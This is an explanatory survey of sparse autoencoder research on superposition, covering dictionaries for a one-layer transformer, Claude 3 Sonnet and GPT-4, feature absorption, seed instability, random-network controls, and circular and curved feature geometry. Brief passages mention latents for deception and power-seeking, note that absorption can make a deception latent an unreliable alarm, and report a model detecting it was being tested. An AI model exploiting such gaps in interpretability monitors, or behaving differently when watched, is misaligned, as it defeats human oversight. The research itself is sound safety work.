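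One of the researchers scored 162 neurons and latents without knowing which were which. He gave each a score out of 14, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the text that activated the unit and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The earlier study of SoLU had relied on strong activations, which can hide polysemantic behaviour, so he judged examples from the whole range of activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis about the unit.

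Latents also scored higher than neurons in automated tests, in which a language model used only an explanation of each latent or neuron to identify the tokens it made more likely. Average accuracy was 74 per cent for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, while guessing would give 50 per cent.

Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated one latent. Its share was 98 per cent among the latent's strongest activations and 25 per cent among its weakest. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. The latent's direction involved at least 27 neurons, so an analyst who looked at neurons one by one would not have found it.

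Interventions confirmed that the latent represented Arabic text. Removing its contribution made Arabic tokens less likely where they should have appeared. When Bricken and colleagues held the latent at its maximum value, the model continued a list of numbers with Arabic text. These results were a real test of the autoencoder because it had been trained only on activations, not on their effects.

The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, with its own autoencoder. They matched each latent in the first autoencoder to the latent in the second with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for a similar matching of neurons. Many latents therefore reflect something both models learned, or at least something in the text both models processed.

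The team measured how much the dictionary left out by replacing the MLP layer's activations with the reconstruction. This kept 79 per cent of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. A dictionary of 131,072 latents kept 94.5 per cent. The team warned that these percentages make the method look better than it is, because a transformer with a much smaller MLP layer can reach similar values.

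One result did not match the toy networks with neurons, where each feature used a small set of neurons. In a replication published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on another one-layer transformer. A single neuron explained about 4 per cent of the dictionary directions well, between two and ten neurons explained another 4 per cent, and the remaining 92 per cent were spread over many neurons. If these directions are features, real features are far less tied to particular neurons than the toy features were.

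### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

It was unclear whether the method would work on commercial models. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder with 100 latents for each neuron in a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought training it might cost more than training the original model.

For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

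Many latents were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, both in programs and in general discussions of such flaws. The team also found latents related to deception and to seeking power, but cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from their existence alone.

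To test their interpretations, Templeton and colleagues steered the model by fixing a latent at a chosen value. They changed only that latent's contribution to the activation vector and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Raising a latent for errors in code made the model report an error in a correct program. Because these values were far outside the normal range, the results are clearer evidence of what a direction can do than of what it does in ordinary use.

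In June 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a top-k autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream activations, taken five sixths of the way through the model over 40 billion tokens of text. Dead latents had been a serious problem for the largest Claude dictionary. Gao and colleagues nearly eliminated them by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error.

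| Study | Model | Latents | Dead | Live latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 4,096 | 4% | 3,900 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

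How good the GPT-4 reconstruction looks depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues' autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on the common one, which compares how much performance the model loses with the reconstruction and how much it loses when the whole stream is set to zero. But setting the stream to zero makes the model perform terribly, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate the computing power needed to train a model that performed as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction. This was about 10 per cent of what GPT-4 had needed.

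The error fell predictably as dictionaries grew, but apparently not to zero. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted much better when it included a term for error that no number of latents could remove. With 32 active latents per token, this remainder was about 20 per cent of the variance. They suggested that some of the activations might be noise or have a different kind of structure. In the toy model, by contrast, every activation vector is exactly a sum of feature directions.

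### How common a concept must be

Even the largest Claude dictionary lacked latents for many things the model could name. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, for example, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them.

The team estimated how often various chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occurred in the training data and checked whether the dictionaries had a latent for each. Common concepts usually had one and rare concepts usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is about once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent almost coincided for the three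 dictionaries.

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. The reconstruction may still carry some information about a concept without its own latent by combining more general latents.

Frequency probably matters so much because, as in the toy model, leaving out a feature increases the loss in proportion to p. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents therefore does best to use them for common concepts. The threshold moved with the size of the dictionary while Claude stayed the same, so it reflects how the autoencoder divides up its latents and is not evidence that Claude itself drops or merges features below some frequency.

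### More latents than dimensions

A conclusive case for superposition requires identifying more features in a layer than it has dimensions. The one-layer model seems to meet this standard. Its dictionary had about 3,600 latents for 512 neurons, not counting dead and extremely rare ones, and most of the latents in the blind sample had a clear meaning. Anthropic did not publish the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, but the 12 million live latents must far outnumber its dimensions. Bricken and colleagues became more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis was true.

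Much of what sparse autoencoders seem to find is built into the method, because they can only describe activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. Suppose a layer stores an angle, such as the time on a clock face, as a point on a circle. A dictionary with 12 latents could assign one to each hour, and a dictionary with 720 could assign one to each minute. Every latent would be sparse and easy to interpret, and there would be far more latents than the circle's two dimensions, even though the layer stores only one quantity.

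Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its directions densely through the space, without revealing any structure. The number of latents therefore does not measure how many features the model has. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64 text, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and larger dictionaries had more.

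Interpretable latents do not prove that a network stores features in superposition either. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar quality scores for dictionaries from trained models and from models with random weights.

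The interventions are better evidence, because the autoencoders did not train on the model's outputs. The interventions make it hard to dismiss latents such as the one for Arabic script as artefacts, and that latent clearly has its own direction, spread over many neurons. But a direction can also span many neurons without superposition, as the rotated pair in the first section showed. The case for superposition still depends on how many such directions are separate features, which no dictionary could determine.

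## What the dictionaries missed or distorted, 2024 to 2026

In the toy model, the features form a fixed list, and a dictionary either contains each one or does not. If a large model's features also form such a list, dictionaries of different sizes and from different training runs should agree on it. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found only partial agreement. They also found that several standard quality scores distinguished poorly between trained dictionaries, or even trained models, and partly random ones.

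### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent. This is called feature splitting. For example, the three base64 latents in Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionary responded to letters, digits and encoded ordinary text, respectively. Splitting alone does little harm, because both the broad and the narrow versions are easy to understand.

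Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has more latents than the network has features.

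Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a more harmful failure in *A is for Absorption*. It occurs when a specific feature (the child) never appears without a more general one (the parent). For example, the word "short" always starts with S.

Let u and v be the parent's and child's directions, which are perpendicular unit vectors. When the child is present, the activation vector is u + v. Representing this vector takes a total activity of 2 with separate latents for u and v, but only √2 (about 1.41) with a single latent along (u + v)/√2, so the L1 penalty favours the merged latent.

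Features that tend to occur together still need separate latents for the inputs where each appears alone. A child feature never appears without its parent, so the dictionary doesn't need a separate latent for it. The parent keeps its own latent, which must now be inactive whenever the child is present. The encoder can do this in one step by taking the dot product of the activation vector with u − v, which gives 1 for the parent alone and 0 for both together.

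Chanin and colleagues showed this with four perpendicular features, each either on or off. The parent was on for 25 per cent of inputs and the child for 5 per cent. Average total activity for this pair is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 with the correct dictionary and 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 with the merged solution. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they were independent, but learned the merged solution when the child appeared only with the parent. Chanin and colleagues called this absorption, because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction.

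To look for absorption in a language model, they used dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In one dictionary, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not activate on "short", although a probe could still detect the S from the model's activations and the model could spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" activated instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

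Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from that latent before zeroing it. The latent was therefore supplying information about the first letter as well as the word.

Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries tested, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. It also occurred in top-k autoencoders. These have no L1 penalty, but merging two latents frees one of the k places for another latent. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where one latent clearly dominates.

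This is a serious problem for anyone using a latent as an alarm. A latent for deception could look reliable on every example people check and still fail to activate in cases that a more specific latent has absorbed. The model itself may represent the parent feature well, as the probe for S shows, so the failure is in the dictionary.

### Different sizes, different seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested what a larger dictionary adds by moving latents between dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Adding a latent from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768 usually made the reconstruction worse if the smaller dictionary already had a similar latent, because it then represented the same thing twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the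 reconstruction. There were 657 of these, including one for "make sure", so the smaller dictionary had missed a good deal of information.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents are indivisible. They trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. The second autoencoder split a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right original latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

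But the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so these parts do not fully account for many of the latents. GPT-2 could also have a real Einstein feature whose direction is close to those of related features. The experiment does not determine which level of detail the model uses. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single autoencoder size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

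Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of top-k autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired latents between the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same partner, with cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

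In a small Pythia model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents shared 42 per cent of them. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. Across nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's latents had no match in any of the others. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

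Dictionaries agreed more when they were smaller, trained for longer, or trained with an L1 penalty instead of top-k. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries with an L1 penalty, had found that more than 90 per cent of latents matched. Larger dictionaries agreed less in these experiments, whereas they should agree more if they were converging on a fixed list of features.

The unmatched latents may matter less than one would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form.

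Some unstable latents nevertheless reflected real structure. In synthetic data with features that occupied several dimensions, different runs found the same small subspace but divided it into different latents. In such cases the subspace is reproducible, but the number of latents in it does not measure how many features the model has. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), *Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*, applies here too, because two dictionaries can do the same job with different latents.

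### The error that remains

Gao and colleagues' scaling formula implied that some reconstruction error would remain however large a dictionary became. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They looked for a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation vector itself:

h − ĥ ≈ Bh.

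The prediction explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. Features that the dictionary has not learned would produce error of this kind. If the dictionary has no direction for a feature, that feature ends up in the error whenever it is present, and a weighted sum of the activations can at least partly detect it.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the error, which B could not predict, stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active latents was about the same. The linear part shrank. Autoencoders trained on the nonlinear part alone reconstructed their target less well than those trained on the linear part, and their latents were harder to interpret. Both parts increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

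One possible cause of the nonlinear error is the encoder, which has to select the active latents in a single step. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search for the best combination on each input, but this reduced the error only slightly. Much of the error may therefore come from structure that adding more single directions does not capture, such as features that lie along curves or occupy several dimensions. The evidence that some error would remain however large the dictionary gets is extrapolated from existing sizes, and the pattern was less clear in other layers.

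### Dictionaries for random networks

Researchers have to judge language-model dictionaries by indirect scores, so it matters how a dictionary would score on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. They adopted this narrower title in a January 2026 revision, replacing the original title's claim that sparse autoencoders "can interpret" such models.

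They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a further control, they ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

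A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each dictionary. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on them. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions often had similar reconstruction quality too.

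This is less strange than it sounds, because a random transformer still carries information about its input. Suppose the input to a layer is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, with few features present. Multiplying it by any matrix A gives

x₁(Aw₁) + x₂(Aw₂) + …,

which is the same sparse sum along new directions. Random weights can therefore preserve sparse structure that was already in the text. A latent that detects a particular word in a random network can have a clear and correct explanation.

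The result also weakens one argument for superposition. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary but typically only a few thousand dimensions in its residual stream, so the tokens' vectors have to overlap even before training. Finding more interpretable latents than dimensions is not enough to show that a model learned to store features in superposition.

Other measures did distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents became more abstract. In random models, most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens even in later layers. A latent like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, is much harder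 to explain as structure carried over from the input.

The size and type of model also matter. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models had noticeably lower explanation scores, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. This may be because useful chess concepts are not sparse in the input, which leaves random weights less to preserve. Heap and colleagues accept that dictionaries for trained models can contain learned features, but they object to treating a high average score as proof that they do.

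### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. They began with synthetic data that had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features present on average. The earlier synthetic test by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had only twice as many features as dimensions. By the toy model's rule of thumb, E·log(n/E), the new data need about 100 dimensions before any constant factor, so the test was demanding.

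When all features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, the top-k autoencoder recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so that measure did not indicate which had found more features.

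For the real model, Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal training with three restricted versions. They tested how well a single latent could identify a concept, such as the language of a passage. They also tried to edit facts by replacing latents, for example moving Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there. These are average results for one layer and one type of autoencoder:

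| Version | Variance explained | Concept accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explanations were also almost as accurate for the version kept near its starting points (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). But no single restricted version matched full training on every measure. The version with directions fixed at random came closest on concepts, while the one kept near its starting points came closest on editing.

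The directions could also move further than "a little" suggests. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but a vector of length 1 can do that and still have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along a learned direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so training could make the overlap about 30 times larger within the limit. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a component of 0.31, the variance explained fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

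The version with fixed directions is a stricter control, and its editing score was much lower. The score averages whether the chosen fact changed and whether the others stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, and 0.55 is a weak result. In the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained dictionaries scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, so editing scores from those layers are weak evidence about any version.

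The concept test has a different weakness. Even with the directions frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active. If the encoder is frozen instead, it still provides more than 70,000 random detectors, some of which will match a given concept by chance. A good score for the best latent is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary as a whole is right.

Fully trained autoencoders still explained significantly more variance than the random versions in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher on concepts and editing in about two thirds of them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the same random versions for comparison.

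### Simpler tools and attempted repairs

Dictionaries did poorly on several tests of usefulness, which they could have passed without containing a model's true features. None of the Gemma dictionaries matched a simple linear probe on the first-letter task. Korznikov and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* lists similar disappointments. It cites *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the method on probing tasks, as evidence of poor generalization. Wu and colleagues found in *AxBench* (2025) that even simple baselines steered language models better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks in March 2025 and made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

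These comparisons favour methods that start with a known target. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, whereas an autoencoder can find features nobody thought to label. A probe is therefore well suited to detecting a known kind of harmful request, but it cannot list the unanticipated features that first made superposition a safety problem. A successful probe also supports only a modest claim. Shi and colleagues place this claim near the bottom of a scale from showing that information is present to explaining how the network uses it.

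In 2025, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed Matryoshka autoencoders to repair the dictionaries. These train several nested dictionaries at once. Each contains all the latents of the smaller ones and has to reconstruct the activations by itself, which should discourage absorption. If a small dictionary contains only the parent's latent, the squared error when the child is present is |u + v|² = 2 if that latent is inactive, but only |v|² = 1 if it is active.

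In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, the Matryoshka design recovered slightly more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones, and overall it did no better than the two other weak designs. That test used independent features, so there was no absorption to prevent. On SynthSAEBench, which includes hierarchies, the Matryoshka design had the lowest average similarity to the true features among the four designs compared. That comparison used only two sparsity settings, but it provides no evidence that nesting alone recovers the true features.

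Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind results, later described his team's move towards more practical goals in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He was influenced in part by Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model showed no misalignment but had detected that it was being tested. Sparse autoencoders remained in use elsewhere. Anthropic still called them "a valuable tool" in a June 2026 update, while some researchers were returning to individual neurons as an alternative.

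## How features are arranged in large models

Researchers have found clusters, circles and curves among the features of large models, often ordered by what the features mean. If the toy model's geometry carried over, the features would form small groups in perpendicular subspaces, mostly opposed pairs with some triangles and pentagons. No one appears to have published a search for such groups in a large model, and Shi and colleagues report these shapes only from toy models.

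### Opposed pairs and triangles

A direct test would calculate each feature's dimensionality and look for values such as 1/2 and 2/3. This requires a complete list of features, because the formula adds up a feature's overlaps with all the others. A faulty dictionary can produce the expected fractions by accident. If two latents have almost the same direction and overlap little with anything else, each has a dimensionality of about 1/2, the same as a feature in an opposed pair.

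Opposed pairs are easier to look for, because their cosine similarity is close to −1. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found many in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, mainly among dense latents, which are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens had a nearly exact opposite.

A dense pair seems to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. For example, one pair tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token. These pairs are probably different from the toy model's, in which two rare and unrelated features share a line. Latents usually cannot be negative, so the dictionary needs two of them to represent both signs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that the pairs disappear when latents are allowed to be negative. The underlying signals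 are real, however. When Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' subspace from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what remained, the new dictionary contained almost no dense latents.

A dictionary can also miss opposed pairs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on toy features with known directions. In several cases, the same latent was the best match for both features in an opposed pair, although it was active for only one of them. Finding few opposed pairs in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has few.

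In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether a large model packs its features mainly to minimize interference. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on DINOv2, an image model whose activations have 768 dimensions. They then compared the overlaps between latents with those between random directions and those between directions spread as far apart as possible. If the model mainly minimized interference, the dictionary should resemble the spread-out set. Instead, its directions overlapped more than random ones, and some formed tight clusters.

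A few pairs of features pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as white and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. The toy model predicts this for features that rarely occur together, but each pair could also be the two ends of one scale. The method may exaggerate the clustering, because it required every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, which may already resemble one another.

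In the toy model, triangles keep unrelated features apart. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked in Gemma 2 9B for a different kind of shape, whose corners stand for alternative states and whose interior points stand for mixtures of them, as when the context leaves the state uncertain. Of 13 candidate groups of latents, 11 looked like triangles and two like tetrahedra. In five groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single latent did. Only one of these five, which apparently represents grammatical person, also scored higher than the control groups when Levinson used it to steer the model.

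### Related features lie close together

Clustering also appears in language models. In the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023 and Templeton and colleagues in 2024, latents with related meanings tended to have similar directions. Splitting one feature into several latents, as dictionaries can do, would by itself produce some of this similarity.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, measured how features were arranged at several scales. Latents that tended to be active together also lay close together, far more than they would if their directions were random, at least when the researchers divided them into a few large groups. The directions were also spread unevenly, with a few axes accounting for much of the spread, especially in the middle layers. At the smallest scale, the researchers found parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman",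 "king" and "queen", which became much clearer after they removed directions for distracting properties such as word length.

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found related structure without using a dictionary, so splitting cannot explain it. They constructed 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. For each axis, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted the model's average activations for one word from those for the other, and averaged the ten differences. The positions of 360 words along these axes correlated with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, with correlations ranging from about 0.3 to above 0.8.

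The axes also overlapped in much the same pattern as the human ratings. The three largest principal components explained more than 45 per cent of the axes' variance in the smaller model and 33 per cent in the larger one, compared with about 9 per cent if all 32 axes were perpendicular and equally long. Pushing the representation of a word towards "beautiful" also changed how the model rated the word on other scales, roughly in proportion to how much the axes overlapped.

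In the toy model, correlated features became perpendicular when there was enough room. The larger Llama model has 8,192 dimensions, more than enough for 32 axes, though it also has to represent many other features. But the researchers chose these axes as broad contrasts, and each may combine several features. Their overlaps therefore show that related concepts share directions, but don't establish that the model's most basic features do.

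### Days and months in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped a dictionary's latents by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shape of the resulting points. In GPT-2 small, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

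Points spread over a plane can represent several simpler features instead of one two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude could be two independent features, while breeds of dog could be separate features of which only one is present at a time. Engels and colleagues called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it in either of these ways. Real features rarely meet this definition exactly, so the researchers turned it into two scores. The groups for days, months and years were among the highest-scoring in GPT-2.

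Interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, GPT-2 also has the circles but cannot do this task, so they may arise for some reason other than calendar arithmetic.

### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues proposed that many clusters and circles come from the way words occur together. They kept the toy model's network but replaced its artificial features with 10,000 common words from Wikipedia. Each feature is 1 if its word occurs in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. The true features are still known, but they now have the frequencies and correlations of real text.

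These correlations can make interference useful. Suppose that "goal" and "wicket" never occur in the same passage, and that "match" occurs exactly when one of them does. Place the three words in a plane with "match" in the middle, 60 degrees from each of the others, and give every direction a squared length of 2/3. "Match" then has a dot product of 1/3 with each of the other words, and "goal" and "wicket" have a dot product of −1/3. For a passage that contains "goal" and "match", the outputs are:

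| Word | Contribution of "goal" | Contribution of "match" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| match | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| wicket | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Two dimensions reproduce three features exactly, without a bias or a ReLU, because the three words vary in only two independent ways. A third of the output for "goal" is interference from "match", and the output would be wrong without it. If "match" appeared alone, its output would be only 2/3, and the other two words would wrongly get 1/3 each.

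This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the three directions add up to 2, compared with 3 if each had length 1. In general, for n features in m dimensions, the total is m for a solution of this kind and about n for one that gives every feature a direction of length 1. With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 and about 10,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours useful interference.

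The trained networks behaved accordingly. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and a principal component analysis of the original word data already gives a circle. Seasonal words were close to the months they occur with, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When all the months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

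Interference from other words can help a network reconstruct a word, while the ReLU removes harmful interference. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In 81 per cent of real passages containing the word, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

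Elhage and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2022. They found that correlated features lie side by side or merge if space is short. But merging lost information, and their experiments did not produce an ordered circle like that of the months. Prieto and colleagues added the case in which features overlap, remain distinguishable and help to reconstruct one another.

### Separate days or a continuous week

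Some circles appear even when the data contain no such correlations. Small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like a clock, represent each number by the sine and cosine of an angle. Prieto and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another. They showed it each pair of cities only once, so no cities occurred together more often than others, yet the network learned something close to each city's coordinates. Keeping only the directions that encoded these coordinates preserved 93 per cent accuracy, while removing them reduced it to 22 per cent.

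Features can be divided into presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there, and value-coding features, which carry a quantity such as a coordinate. The months can form a circle through superposition, as 12 overlapping presence-coding features, or without it, as two value-coding features that together give an angle.

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah suggested that if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that its circle of weekdays is continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran a thorough test of this kind in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states.

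The researchers gave the model sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Tuesday" for many combinations of hour and day. In the plane of the weekday circle, changing the hour moved a day's position by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours lay outside the plane. Moving the activations along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted, but moving them along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

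Gupta and colleagues also moved the activations around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. This may be partly because the days' names are separate tokens, but a weaker version of the pattern remained after the researchers excluded those tokens from the output. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. The circle, the best-known multidimensional feature, may therefore be closer to seven overlapping directions in calendar order.

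### A curve that counts characters

A stronger case for a continuous feature comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to count the characters in the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found ten latents that respond to overlapping ranges of this count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. About two are active at a time.

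The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. The ten latents lie at intervals along this curve, and interpolating between neighbouring ones approximates all 150 points well. An analyst with only the dictionary would see ten separate features, although the model seems to represent a single quantity.

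The curve is a compromise that stores the count so that neighbouring values are similar and distant ones distinguishable. To keep 150 values far enough apart on a straight line, the model would need very long activation vectors for the high counts. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this but use up 150 dimensions.

The compromise leaves a pattern in which nearby counts overlap positively, more distant ones negatively, and still more distant ones positively again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The toy model's regular shapes had come from a similar problem with repulsion alone. Adding attraction between similar values is enough to replace the separate corners with a rippling curve.

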